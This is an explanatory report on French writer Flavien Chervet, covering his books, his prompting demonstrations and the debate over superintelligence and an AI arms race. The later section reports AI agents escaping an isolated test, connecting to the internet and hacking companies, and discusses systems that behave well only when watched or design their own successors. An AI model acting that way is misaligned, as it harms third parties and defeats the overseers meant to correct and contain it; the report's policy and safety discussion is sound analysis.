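# Flavien Chervet on prompting, generative AI and the risks of superintelligence

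## Flavien Chervet's career, books and public appearances

Flavien Chervet (born 1993) is a French author, speaker and entrepreneur who writes about artificial intelligence for people outside the field. He teaches people at work how to get useful results from generative AI, and he warns about the far more capable systems that may follow. Between 2023 and 2025 he published two essays, a manual and a comic. He founded Studio Entremondes and, by his own account, co-founded a private school in Lyon. He also organises AI meetups in Paris and Lyon, writes poetry and makes digital art.

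Most of these details come from a short professional biography that Chervet included at the end of his slides for a talk called *Intelligences numériques*. The slides are undated, but the newest books they list are from 2025. His birth year comes from the French defence libraries' catalogue record for his *Hyperarme* (2025). A speaker's own biography is normally good evidence for job titles and publication dates, but much weaker evidence for how important the work is.

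### Four terms

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request, while earlier AI systems mostly sorted or analysed existing data. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise (2023) make this distinction in their business handbook *Le guide de l'IA générative*.

These systems are built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can use for many different tasks. Viseur (2025) explains how language models are developed in *Rédiger des prompts efficaces (promptologie)*, a seminar at the University of Mons in Belgium. Developers first train a foundation model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web. They then specialise it with further training and build it into a product. GPT-4o is a model in this sense, while ChatGPT is the technical system around it, which a company may set up for a particular job.

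A prompt is the written instruction a user gives to a generative AI system. The French agricultural research institute INRAE explains in *L'art du prompt* (2026) that the system does not guess what the user wants, so the quality of the answer depends directly on the wording.

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Some people use a stricter definition. The notes to *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, describe a system that could outperform all humans at every cognitive task. Chervet uses the word on his slides without defining it.

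### IRIIG, Studio Entremondes and the meetups

The International Research Institute for Innovation and Growth (IRIIG) is the best documented of Chervet's workplaces. It is mainly a teaching institution, despite its name, and offers fourth- and fifth-year courses in innovation management. Debrandt, Denjean and Hooge (2020), in *Cas d'écoles*, profiled it for the Lyon metropolitan authority as one of five private ventures trying something new in higher education. At the time of the study, IRIIG was based in H7, a start-up incubator in Lyon's Confluence district.

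The school is based on the idea that any fixed set of skills will eventually go out of date. Its motto is therefore "learning to learn and to unlearn", and students spend much of their time on real assignments, such as consulting for local start-ups or working with charities. About 80 people taught there in 2020, a quarter of them permanent staff. The school required no particular academic background and selected applicants for qualities like creativity, cooperation and critical thinking. Fees were €11,000 a year, although the school awarded scholarships worth more than a tenth of its turnover. The French state recognised one of its qualifications at master's level, which allowed students to fund their studies through work-study contracts.

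There is a discrepancy about who founded it. Chervet's slides give his role as "co-founder and innovation director". Debrandt and colleagues name only one founder, Stephan Galy, who created the school in 2019, and they do not mention Chervet. This need not be a contradiction. Their profile is a single page, which is not where one would look for a full list of partners, and a person can also become a partner after the launch and take the title then. But nothing in the study supports the word "co-founder", so for now it rests on Chervet's word. (The study is also too old to help with the other half of the title, as he could have become innovation director at any point after it appeared.)

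IRIIG trains managers and focuses on how organisations cope with technical change. On the slide, Chervet lists no degree, research post or scientific publication, and calls himself an AI expert in the same line as "speaker, entrepreneur, author and philosopher-poet". That is a good background for explaining AI to the people who use it, but it gives him no special authority on technical questions, such as how soon superintelligence might arrive. His arguments on those questions depend on the evidence he provides.

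Chervet says he founded Studio Entremondes but does not say what it produces. He also describes himself as a community leader for two meetup groups, one in Lyon and one in Paris, but does not give their size. The Paris group is called "IA Générale", or general AI, a phrase that usually refers to systems with a human range of abilities.

### The books

*Hypercreation*, an essay on AI and creativity, came first, in 2023, when a writer who could explain AI in French had a ready audience. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in 60 days, compared with 270 for TikTok, according to figures quoted in de Sousa Cardoso and Parise's handbook. The handbook also cites a 2022 Ipsos survey in which the French were the least likely of the nationalities polled to say that AI products have more advantages than drawbacks. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise suspect that this reflects a critical spirit, but perhaps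 also a poor grasp of what AI is and does.

Their handbook, published in October 2023, is also one of the few places where somebody else vouches for Chervet. In the acknowledgements, the two authors thank him, Giada Pistilli and Fabien Zaccari as outside experts with whom they had compared views. They don't say what he contributed, and one line of thanks is thin evidence, but it does show that people writing on the same subject were consulting him in the year of his first book.

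*Hyperprompt*, a manual on writing prompts, followed in 2024. Chervet bills it as the French reference manual on the subject, which is hard to check without sales figures or a list of courses that use the book. Others were also covering the subject. The handbook of the previous autumn already had a chapter on prompt engineering and fifty practical worksheets on using generative AI. By February 2025 Viseur was teaching prompt writing to colleagues in a 45-minute lunchtime seminar, and INRAE has since issued its own short guide.

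With *Hyperarme*, in 2025, Chervet turned to geopolitics. The full title is *Hyperarme : anatomie d'une intranquilité planétaire*, roughly "Hyperweapon: anatomy of a planetary unease". It is a small-format essay of 322 pages, with graphs, tables and a glossary, about the choice between an AI arms race and international cooperation. The defence libraries file it under cooperation, artificial intelligence, and the military applications of artificial intelligence. Their holding a copy shows that the subject interests them, and nothing more than that. (Anyone looking for the record should know that its title line misspells the author as "Charvet".)

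*HELO*, also from 2025, is a comic about the arrival of superintelligences. Chervet classes it as *prospective*, the French term for the systematic study of possible futures.

Chervet's books of 2023 and 2024 are about what a person can do with generative AI, while both of his 2025 books are about where AI might lead. He continued to cover the earlier subject, and the slides on which he lists both 2025 books are largely a demonstration of prompting. He lists nothing later than 2025 there, but the slides are undated, so the list doesn't show whether he published another book in 2026.

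### A publisher close to the author

All four books come from the same small Grenoble publisher, Éditions Nullius in verba, which Chervet abbreviates to NIV. *Hyperarme* is part of its series "Les Artifices de la Création", which began in 2023 and which Chervet coordinates.

Chervet wrote *Hyperarme* and also coordinates the series it appears in, so the series does not by itself provide an independent check on the book. A series editor usually decides which manuscripts to take and is often the first person to tell an author that a chapter does not work or a claim needs a source. Someone else at the publisher may well have read the manuscript critically, or Chervet may have sent it to specialists. Library records do not normally list such readers, so their absence from this one proves little. For comparison, de Sousa Cardoso and Parise published the 2023 handbook with De Boeck Supérieur, an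 established educational publisher, and they thank two editors by name for challenging them to write it.

The factual claims in *Hyperarme*, for example about military programmes or the pace of AI progress, rest on the author's authority alone until someone compares them with the underlying sources. This doesn't make the book wrong, since many careful books come from tiny presses and large publishers rarely check facts line by line either. The publisher's name, *Nullius in verba*, is also the motto of the Royal Society in London and means roughly "take nobody's word for it".

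### Talks and other appearances

Chervet's only public appearance documented in any detail is his undated talk *Intelligences numériques*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "the heart of a civilisational revolution". It covered foundation models and what people can do with them at work. The slides are on the professional website of the tourism body for the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, which presumably hosted the talk. This would fit one of his examples, in which he writes a job advertisement for Vulcania, a theme park in the region. The talk was also partly promotional, and near the end he invites the audience to visit the website of *HELO* and then the publisher's site, where they can find his other books.

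The meetups in Paris and Lyon are public events too, but Chervet gives no dates or topics for individual sessions. A limited search under his name found no podcast, YouTube or television appearances. This is weak evidence that there were none, particularly since he puts "speaker" first when describing his work.

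## Prompting as a working method, and its effect on jobs and creative work

On one of his slides, Chervet calls prompting "a new key skill for all occupations". He supports the claim with demonstrations in which he writes a job advertisement, edits a picture and designs an imaginary piece of jewellery. The slides include the full prompts, so anyone can follow the method or try it. A search found no extract or review of *Hyperprompt*, so the method described here comes from the talk, and the manual may cover more.

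### A job advertisement for Vulcania

Chervet starts with the request most people would type, 14 words in French asking for a job description to help find an innovation project manager. A chatbot will produce one, but it has no information about the employer, so the result would suit a bank as well as a theme park.

He then rewrites the request as a prompt of about 160 words.

| Part of the prompt | What Chervet writes | What the short request leaves open |
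|---|---|---|
| Role instruction | The model is an expert in human resources and employer branding. It writes clear, original job descriptions with some humour and lines that catch the eye. | The tone |
| Context | The user is head of human resources at Vulcania. The job is in Clermont-Ferrand. The candidate should be creative, experienced and familiar with generative AI and prompt engineering, and will create new visitor activities and speed up the staff's move to digital tools. | The employer, the place, the duties and the kind of person wanted |
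| Task | Propose a job description for this profile. | Nothing, as the task is the same |
| Method: source material | First take information and wording from the park's web page on its social and environmental policy. | What the employer cares about and how it describes itself |
| Method: style and length | Use a surprising metaphor, add humour and be very thorough. | How original and how long the text should be |

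The context contains most of the information the model needs. No system could work out from the words "innovation project manager" that the job involves inventing activities for visitors to a volcano park. The role instruction contains no facts about the job. In it, Chervet describes a writing style through an imaginary writer, and he asks for the humour again a few lines later, so the prompt would lose little without the role.

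The long prompt also has gaps. Chervet asks for a very thorough job description but gives no salary, type of contract or start date. The chatbot can leave these blank or fill them in with plausible details. In *L'art du prompt* (2025), a short guide to prompting, the University of Bordeaux warns that a chatbot predicts the most probable words and that the result is sometimes false or invented. If the chatbot cannot open the link to the park's website, it may also invent details about the park. A head of human resources would spot a wrong salary at once, but might well miss an invented environmental commitment in a paragraph about the park's values.

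Chervet edits the picture with a single sentence, asking the system to add a hotel complex, blended into the landscape, at the end of the path. He gives no role or method, because the picture already supplies the context. A prompt only has to be long when the system lacks information the user has.

### The jewellery example

The longest demonstration is a prompt chain, a series of prompts in which each result becomes material for the next. Its heading promises a unique jewellery concept in five minutes. There are four prompts:

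1. **Concepts.** Chervet gives the model the role of a great jeweller known for original pieces. He asks for four artists from far outside jewellery, with colourful, graphic and abstract styles, and for a jewellery concept inspired by each.
2. **Image description.** He writes that "we are keeping concept X" and asks for a description of it in English. This must be a single sentence of visual keywords that includes the artist's name, and it must end with a fixed formula for a black background, fine detail and dramatic light.
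3. **Song.** He wants an elegant opera with piano to accompany the piece. The model must write one English sentence that starts with "An opera", describes a musical style to match the jewellery, and then gives the theme of the lyrics.
4. **Web page.** He asks for the code of a page with the image and an audio player on the left. On the right are the name of the piece, a poetic text that the model has to write, and a box where visitors can leave their email address.

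The detour through the four artists is the cleverest part. A model that predicts probable words will probably answer a plain request for an "original" jewel with something fairly typical of jewels people call original. Chervet makes the model start from the artists instead. He also splits the work into two steps, so the user sees where each idea comes from and can reject a bad source along with its concept.

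In the second and third prompts, the chatbot writes instructions for other systems, one that makes images and one that makes music. Chervet asks for a string of keywords, an odd format, because he wants to paste it into an image generator. Both prompts include a sample of the output he wants. Viseur calls this a "one-shot" prompt, as opposed to a "zero-shot" prompt, which has no example. The Vulcania prompt is zero-shot. Chervet gives an example where the format is unusual, since this is often the quickest way to explain a format.

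The user's most visible decision is the choice of concept X, for which Chervet gives no criteria. But he had made many other decisions before the model wrote anything. He had chosen abstract artists, a black background, an opera and a dark grey web page, and the model filled in the rest. Somebody also has to judge whether each result is good enough to pass on. The chain contains no prompt for that, and a mistake at the start would carry through to the song and the web page.

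Five minutes of prompting produces a presentation of a jewel. The sample image description in the slides is for earrings in "white gold or silver", with "pear or marquise cuts". An image generator can make a handsome picture with either metal, but a jeweller has to choose one, and the choice affects the price, the weight and how the piece wears. The web page is also limited. Chervet asks only for HTML and CSS, which define a page's content and appearance, so the email box would look finished but would not collect addresses until someone connected it to a server or a mailing service. Mock-ups like these may be enough for a client pitch.

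The earrings may not be "unique" either. Chervet asks for artists whom jewellers have never used, but he includes no step to check this, and a user from outside the trade could not easily tell. He also puts the artist's name into the image description, which pushes the picture towards that artist's style. The prompt does not limit the choice to artists who are long dead or who have agreed to it, which anyone who wanted to sell the earrings would have to consider.

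### How the method compares with other French guides

Chervet's prompting method is close to the standard one. The University of Bordeaux also recommends a role, a context, a clear task and constraints on the output. Viseur teaches the ACTIF scheme, which stands for action, context, tone, identity and format. Université Paris-Saclay's guide for library users lists a role, a general task, a precise request and a format. *Le B-A BA du prompt pour maîtriser l'IA* (Cavazza, 2025) presents several such methods and explains which situations suit each. The prompts in Chervet's talk are lively, but readers could find most of their structure elsewhere for free.

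The guides differ in how easily a user can check their requirements. The University of Bordeaux's worked example is a one-hour beginners' course on prompting for university lecturers, which must include definitions, a practical section and a discussion, all set out in a table. A user can check these requirements in seconds. Most of what Chervet asks for in the Vulcania prompt, such as a surprising metaphor, is a matter of taste, so the user has to read the whole text to judge it. This suits an advertisement but would be a poor model for a contract summary or a safety notice, where the user should spell out what the text must contain.

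The Bordeaux guide also suggests a more relaxed approach, starting with a general question and refining it after seeing the answer. For a quick task this is probably better than composing 160 words in advance. The long prompt is worth the effort for a task that a department repeats every month, because colleagues can save it and change only the facts.

Another option is to let the AI write the prompt. Hub France IA's *Comment faire générer son prompt ?* (2025) contains a template for this, which opens with the role instruction "you are an expert in prompt engineering". The user fills in the blanks, names the AI system that will receive the prompt, and specifies a tone or a visual style. If a chatbot can turn rough notes into a well-organised prompt, the four-part structure is not much of a skill to learn, though someone who knows the job still has to supply the notes.

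### Do role instructions work?

Chervet begins both of his long demonstrations by giving the model a role, and most of the guides also start with one. A role can only change which parts of its training a model draws on, without adding to that training. This differs from asking a recruitment expert instead of a passer-by for a job description, since the expert knows more about the task.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tests this in a controlled comparison of four ways of prompting across 1,140 open-ended questions, 38 expert roles and six subject areas. Overall, the roles made only a small difference. Answers given in a role seemed more expert, structured and professional, but they were also harder to read and less direct.

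The effect depended on the subject. Roles did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology, where a structured, expert style was useful. The plain prompt often did better on questions that asked for an explanation of a concept, because they needed a short, clear answer. The researchers also tested software that picks a suitable role for each question. A hybrid search method picked better roles than one that relied only on embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, but better roles did not remove the trade-off.

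The comparison is large, but the researchers wrote the questions around the roles instead of collecting them from real users, and they tested a limited set of models. "Seemed more expert" is also a worrying kind of improvement in medicine, because a patient may trust an answer more when it sounds like a doctor's, even if it is no more correct.

According to Mean CEO's blog post *Research*, a 2026 paper on a system called PRISM found that expert roles improved style, formatting and instruction-following but reduced accuracy on tasks that depend on recalled facts, logic, mathematics or programming. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the larger comparison. The two findings are still reasonably consistent, because a professional tone can improve an open-ended answer but doesn't help with a test question that has a right answer.

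A role instruction is a reasonable choice for the job advertisement because it may make the text sound more professional. It will not improve the model's knowledge of recruitment, which is the reason most people would give for using one. Chervet also uses the instruction to ask directly for clarity and humour, which should help to offset the loss of readability that the researchers found. In the jewellery concept, a role instruction can do little harm to accuracy because there are few facts to get wrong.

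The web page is a harder case because Chervet asks for working code, apparently in the same conversation where he told the model it was a great jeweller. If the PRISM result holds for current models, it might be better to copy the finished concept into a new conversation and ask for the code there without a role. The difference may be too small to notice on such a simple page.

Chervet's before-and-after demonstration cannot settle any of this, because his second prompt adds a role, a context, a source and a list of stylistic wishes all at once, and any of them could explain a better result. An employer could test the effect of the context by running the short request, then the same request with the context added, then the full prompt, and having colleagues rate the advertisements without knowing which prompt produced each one. Most of the improvement would probably come from the context.

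### Better models, memory and agents

Some of the guides' advice may not stay useful for long. The University of Bordeaux notes that chatbots can now refer to earlier conversations and adapt to a user's style and preferences, which reduces the need to write a complex prompt every time. For example, a head of human resources who uses the same chatbot every week should not have to explain what Vulcania is each time.

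Advice has shifted in the same direction. In a chapter for people who work with digital maps, the French publisher D-BookeR tells readers to learn a structured way of stating what they need instead of hunting for the one right sentence. The chapter also attributes differences in quality almost always to the clarity of the request rather than the model. This is sound advice for someone who has just received a disappointing answer, but it is too strong as a general rule, since a weak model can fail at a hard programming task however clearly the user describes it.

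*La Promptothèque* (2026), a guide by the Quebec consultancy Analyweb, has a chapter on "context engineering", or preparing a working framework for the model instead of a single prompt. Another chapter covers a Socratic method in which the model asks the user questions before answering. This method would suit the Vulcania case well, because a chatbot that first asked about the salary and the contract would fill the gaps in Chervet's prompt without the user having to think of them in advance.

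AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as a web browser, could take over still more. An agent could find the park's web page without a link. In the jewellery example, it could send the description to an image generator, save the picture under the right name and build the page around it. The user would no longer need to know that image generators respond well to strings of keywords.

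The user would still have to say which candidate the park wants and which concept to keep. Agents could even make this harder. Chervet's chain stops after every prompt, so the user has a chance to catch mistakes along the way. A user who gives one instruction and gets back a finished web page has to find them all at the end. These arguments are based on how the tools work. A proper test would give the same agent to people with and without training in prompting and compare their results.

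The slide's claim is partly right. People in many occupations will need to explain a task clearly to an AI system and judge the result. Specific techniques, such as role instructions and fixed endings for image descriptions, seem much less likely to last, and some already help less than their popularity suggests.

### Work, creativity and authenticity

Chervet's broader views on these subjects are hard to establish. The sources found for this report include no interview or extract in which he sets out the argument of *Hypercreation*. The headings "From an answer to a result" and "The place of authenticity" appear near the end of the talk with no text below them, so he presumably explained them aloud. In the Vulcania prompt, the ideal candidate knows prompt engineering and uses it to speed up daily work, but this is a detail in an invented job advertisement and weak evidence of his views on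 employment.

Other French writers give reasons to qualify the claim that prompting is a key skill for every occupation. In *IA et travail*, a policy note for SKEMA Publika, Gaie and Langlois-Berthelot (2026) argue that the usual debate about which jobs will vanish overlooks how AI will test what work is really worth. They expect winners and losers, retraining, social conflict and strategic mistakes, but also see a chance to separate substantial skills from mere procedures.

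Prompting is part procedure and part skill. Filling in a role, a context, a task and a format is a procedure, and with Hub France IA's template the machine already does much of it. Knowing that a theme park needs someone who can invent activities for visitors, and recognising that person in a pile of applications, is a substantial skill that comes from experience in the job.

The French magazine WE DEMAIN, in *Avec l'IA, le vrai choc n'est pas la disparition des métiers* (2026), expects AI to transform occupations more than it abolishes them. It warns that people will need to understand what AI changes in their work as well as how to use it. It considers young graduates especially exposed, because AI can speed up or absorb the first tasks through which they learn a job.

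Both pieces are arguments about where work is heading, and neither measures jobs lost or gained. Still, Chervet's example of drafting a job advertisement illustrates the worry about graduates. This is a typical task for a junior member of a human resources team. If a chatbot writes the draft, the junior saves an afternoon but may not get the practice that would have taught them to notice that the salary was missing.

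## Superintelligence, loss of control and international cooperation

On his slides, Chervet describes *Hyperarme* as an essay on the geopolitics of AI. A search found no extract, interview or review, so the fullest account of its argument is the five-sentence summary in the French defence libraries' catalogue record for Chervet's book. Summaries like this usually come from the publisher, and he may or may not have written it himself. The argument has three steps:

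1. Artificial superintelligences are coming.
2. Humanity has to choose between two courses. On the Manhattan Project path, it makes AI the most dangerous weapon of mass destruction in history. On the CERN path, it makes AI the occasion for the largest international cooperation in history.
3. The choice will decide whether people keep control of what they have created.

The summary gives no date or reasons for the first step, which is normal for a blurb. The third step depends on an unstated premise, that people are more likely to lose control of AI in an arms race than in a joint project.

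Superintelligence also poses two different dangers. The first is that a country could win the race, keep perfect control of its superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, just as the owner of a weapon of mass destruction can control it and use it on others. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system, so its owner is in danger too. The title *Hyperarme* ("hyperweapon") fits the first danger, while the last sentence of the summary fits the second.

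The comic *HELO* starts from the same premise. Chervet gives no plot for it on the slides, so the comic could follow either path or neither. (The title of the slide file begins with 20251007, so he probably gave the talk on 7 October 2025.)

A search found no statement by Chervet on regulation, the EU AI Act, a pause in AI development or a treaty.

### Are superintelligences coming?

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument for the first step in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could do the same, and people would soon be far behind. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) trace this line of thought from Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to recent works such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

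The weak point in the argument is "soon", because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or may depend on experiments and computer chips that take time however clever the designer is.

Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, rejects the premise. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), an interview from a conference in Marseille that November, she argues that the big technology companies promise superintelligence because they have invested so much in language models that they can't easily turn back. She also argues that systems that process little besides text do not understand the world, so they can only react and will never be able to produce a plan of action.

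The argument about motive is popular in France. Fortune (2024) reported that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, had already called his rivals' fascination with such machines "very religious". But Mistral also sells AI and competes with the companies making the grand predictions, so if a commercial interest discredits their forecasts, it should also count against Mensch's doubts.

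In any case, many of the people who worry about superintelligence have nothing to sell. On 22 October 2025, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025), a group of scientists, policymakers and actors called for a halt to its development until it is proven safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signers, as well as the two most cited scientists of all time. Asking governments to prohibit a product would be a strange way to advertise it. (Some signatures are worth less than others as evidence. The Decoder also lists Prince Harry and Richard Branson, neither of whom is an authority on language models.)

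Much of the technical argument is now out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* points out that the problem had been open for more than 160 years. Such a proof takes a long series of steps that depend on one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a system that only reacts.

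*L’IA va-t-elle vraiment « tous nous tuer » ?*, published in Frustration Magazine in September 2026, gives a less welcome example. That July, AI agents from OpenAI got out of a supposedly isolated test, connected to the internet and hacked several companies. The agents completed a task that requires planning, whether or not they understood it.

Part of Devillers's objection still holds. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, still doubts that language models can reach general intelligence. Zoom Tech reports his argument that today's systems fail at physical tasks a child learns naturally. He is working on "world models", which would learn how their surroundings behave and plan accordingly. Devillers finds this approach promising. She describes systems that would predict the next action instead of the next word, and expects "tomorrow's power" to come from them.

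She may disagree with the summary of *Hyperarme* mainly about the route to superintelligence and its timing. If superintelligence needs a new kind of system, it may arrive later. But a machine that could plan and act in the physical world would, if anything, be harder to control than a chatbot.

The French trade-union magazine NVO raises a political objection in *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), arguing that talk of extinction allows the technology giants to steer public debate and influence regulation. This could be true even if the danger is real. NVO goes too far in adding that research has refuted the extinction theory, because researchers can show what is wrong with a particular system but can't refute a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

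After going through five extinction scenarios, Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) suggests that the most credible danger may be the more ordinary harm AI does to societies through unemployment, disinformation and division. None of this requires superintelligence, and the choice in *Hyperarme* would do little about it, since a system built by fifty governments could put as many people out of work as one built by a company.

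### What the Manhattan Project and CERN were

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve states founded in 1954. The two were run in almost opposite ways, and the leading AI companies don't closely resemble either.

| | Manhattan Project | CERN | Leading AI companies |
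|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US Army, under General Leslie Groves | A council in which each member state has one vote | Executives and boards, under growing pressure from governments |
| Who pays | The US government | Member states, largely according to national income | Investors and customers |
| Secrecy | Most workers knew only what their own task required | The founding convention requires CERN to make its results public | Companies publish some research but guard their best models |
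| Product | A weapon for one customer | Knowledge about particles | General-purpose systems on sale to the public |

Private companies worked on the Manhattan Project as contractors. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the result and was the only customer. AI companies own their systems and sell them to customers from schoolchildren to armies, so a government that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI would first have to take over the companies or hire them as contractors.

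The comparison works better for the psychology of a race. The Americans began because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, and hardly anybody followed him. A race can continue after its original justification has gone, because by then people have careers, budgets and a nearly finished product to consider.

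Secrecy also failed to keep the bomb in American hands for long. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from spies inside the project, but it still had to build a plant to make the plutonium. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so someone who stole one would not need to build an equivalent plant to produce it.

CERN has succeeded partly because its members gave up little by sharing research. Its convention excludes military work, and countries lose no military or commercial advantage when others learn about a new particle. Countries would give up more by sharing AI research, because the result is often the product itself and sometimes also a weapon.

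### How a race could lead to loss of control

The announcement that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was resigning prompted Rob Grams's article in Frustration Magazine. According to Coxon, people at the company understand what is at stake but are racing to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Grams calls the situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody knows the risk and nobody slows down.

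A small model with invented numbers makes the logic easier to check. Suppose two developers are trying to build the same system. Finishing first is worth 10 points, and a tie is worth 5 points each. A developer who hurries always beats a careful one. A system built carefully has a 10% chance of escaping control, compared with 30% for one built in a hurry, and an escape by either system hurts both developers equally. The table gives the average result for one developer.

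| | Escape costs 20, rival is careful | Escape costs 20, rival hurries | Escape costs 40, rival is careful | Escape costs 40, rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | −6 | 1 | −12 |
| Hurry | 4 | −1 | −2 | −7 |

When an escape carries a 20-point penalty, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and end up with −1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful, and the risk of an escape rises from 10% to 30%. In this true prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful would be worthless because each side would gain by breaking it.

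When the loss from an escape is 40, a developer whose rival is careful now does better by being careful too, and hurries only if it expects the rival to hurry. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Coxon's description of Anthropic sounds more like this game. "Nobody else will act responsibly" is a belief about rivals that inspectors with good evidence could change.

This matters for the argument of *Hyperarme*, because cooperation should become easier the worse loss of control would be, at least between developers who agree on how bad it would be. But they may well disagree, and a single developer who puts the harm at 20 will hurry regardless, which gives the others a reason to hurry too.

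Hurrying could raise the risk in several ways. Testing takes weeks or months, during which a rival may catch up. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw may keep it secret instead of warning the others. Governments may also hesitate to restrain their own companies. The speaker in an interview published by Caisse des Dépôts, a French public investor, blames weak American regulation on a wish for world domination and an economic war with China.

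Letting AI do the research is probably the most worrying approach. In July 2026, employees of several rival AI companies signed a joint statement that singled out AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them (Fortune, 2026). A company in a race has a strong incentive to allow this, since human researchers are slow and can't work around the clock. More broadly, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes a widening gap between what AI systems can do and the means of controlling them in AI-Phi's seminar *Are We Losing Control?*.

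On the other hand, even a developer in a hurry wants a system that obeys. The Manhattan Project physicists were in a race, but they still calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and concluded that it could not. However, they had a theory of nuclear reactions to work from, and AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a much more capable system will behave.

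Real incidents give this argument only limited support. Frustration Magazine sees a warning sign in Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which moved to the left after its developers changed it to sound less progressive. The developers failed to predict the effect of their change, but they could still correct Grok or switch it off. The escape of OpenAI's agents is much closer to a loss of control. Neither case shows that a race was to blame, because a careful developer with no rivals could also build a faulty test environment.

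### Would cooperation solve the problem?

Cooperation would not by itself solve the technical problem of finding out whether a system smarter than its inspectors is safe or only behaves well while they are watching. Clearer Thinking also raised this question in its episode on an international agreement. A joint project could give researchers more time to work on the problem, let them share their failures, and spare them from choosing between publishing a safety method and keeping an advantage.

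More time helps only if the control problem can be solved, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that there is no guarantee it can be. He wants countries to agree not to build superintelligence at all. If he is right, a CERN for AI that succeeded in building it would lead to the same disaster as the arms race, only later. The summary of *Hyperarme* does not make clear whether the great cooperation is meant to build superintelligence or prevent it.

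"CERN for AI" is also the name of actual proposals. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues present theirs, *CERN for AI*, as "the EU's seat at the table". They wrote it for the International Center for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that has also published a blueprint for the institution. In another paper, CFG complains that Europe is behind its rivals in computing infrastructure, investment and talent. It welcomes the EU's InvestAI plan as a foundation for safe and competitive European AI. The plan is meant to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories.

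This is a much smaller idea than the one in *Hyperarme*. Europeans would cooperate with each other, partly to keep up with the United States and China. The original CERN was founded for a similar reason, since European physicists were losing ground to the Americans after the war, but a new particle accelerator did not threaten anybody. A strong European AI laboratory might give Europe the standing to insist on safety rules, or it might be one more competitor in the race. Devillers also wants European cooperation, and her model is Airbus, the aircraft maker that France and Germany built up together and that has competed very successfully with Boeing for half a century.

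A worldwide version would have a more serious problem, because CERN's openness conflicts with the need to control a dangerous technology. If the laboratory shared its models with every member, any member could copy them, remove the safeguards and put them to military use. Keeping them locked away would require guards, security clearances and secret research, and the laboratory would begin to look like an international Manhattan Project. Whoever ran it would also hold enormous power. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting one vote per country on a superintelligence, though that is a reasonable way to make decisions about a particle accelerator.

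A laboratory that studied only safety would avoid much of this. It could test models and publish methods for controlling them without building the most capable systems itself. But it would need the companies to give it access, and it would do nothing to stop them from racing.

### Courses between the two

Besides the two paths described in the summary of *Hyperarme*, countries can compete and set limits at the same time, as they did with nuclear weapons. The lasting institution of the nuclear age was an inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI raised the idea of a similar body for AI at a summit in India in February 2026.

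Inspection might be feasible because training the most advanced models takes a great deal of electricity and huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Clearer Thinking asked whether chip tracking, training thresholds and inspections could buy time. A threshold would require developers to declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and inspectors could check these declarations against the chips they had counted. The threshold would need constant revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

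The AI company employees also took a middle course in their statement. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a comment quoted by The Decoder, described the call to prohibit superintelligence as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. An open letter in 2023 had called for a six-month pause, but the industry carried on at the same pace.

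The diplomacy of autumn 2026 also belongs in this middle ground. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Such a rule would address AI as a weapon but leave both countries free to race towards superintelligence. The incident channel may be more useful against loss of control, since a government attacked by an escaped AI agent needs a way to find out quickly that nobody ordered the attack.

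Companies have no seat on CERN's council, but ten of them joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The signatories, who include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In terms of the model above, the signatories have promised caution but given each other few ways to check it, and some of their strongest rivals are not bound by the text.

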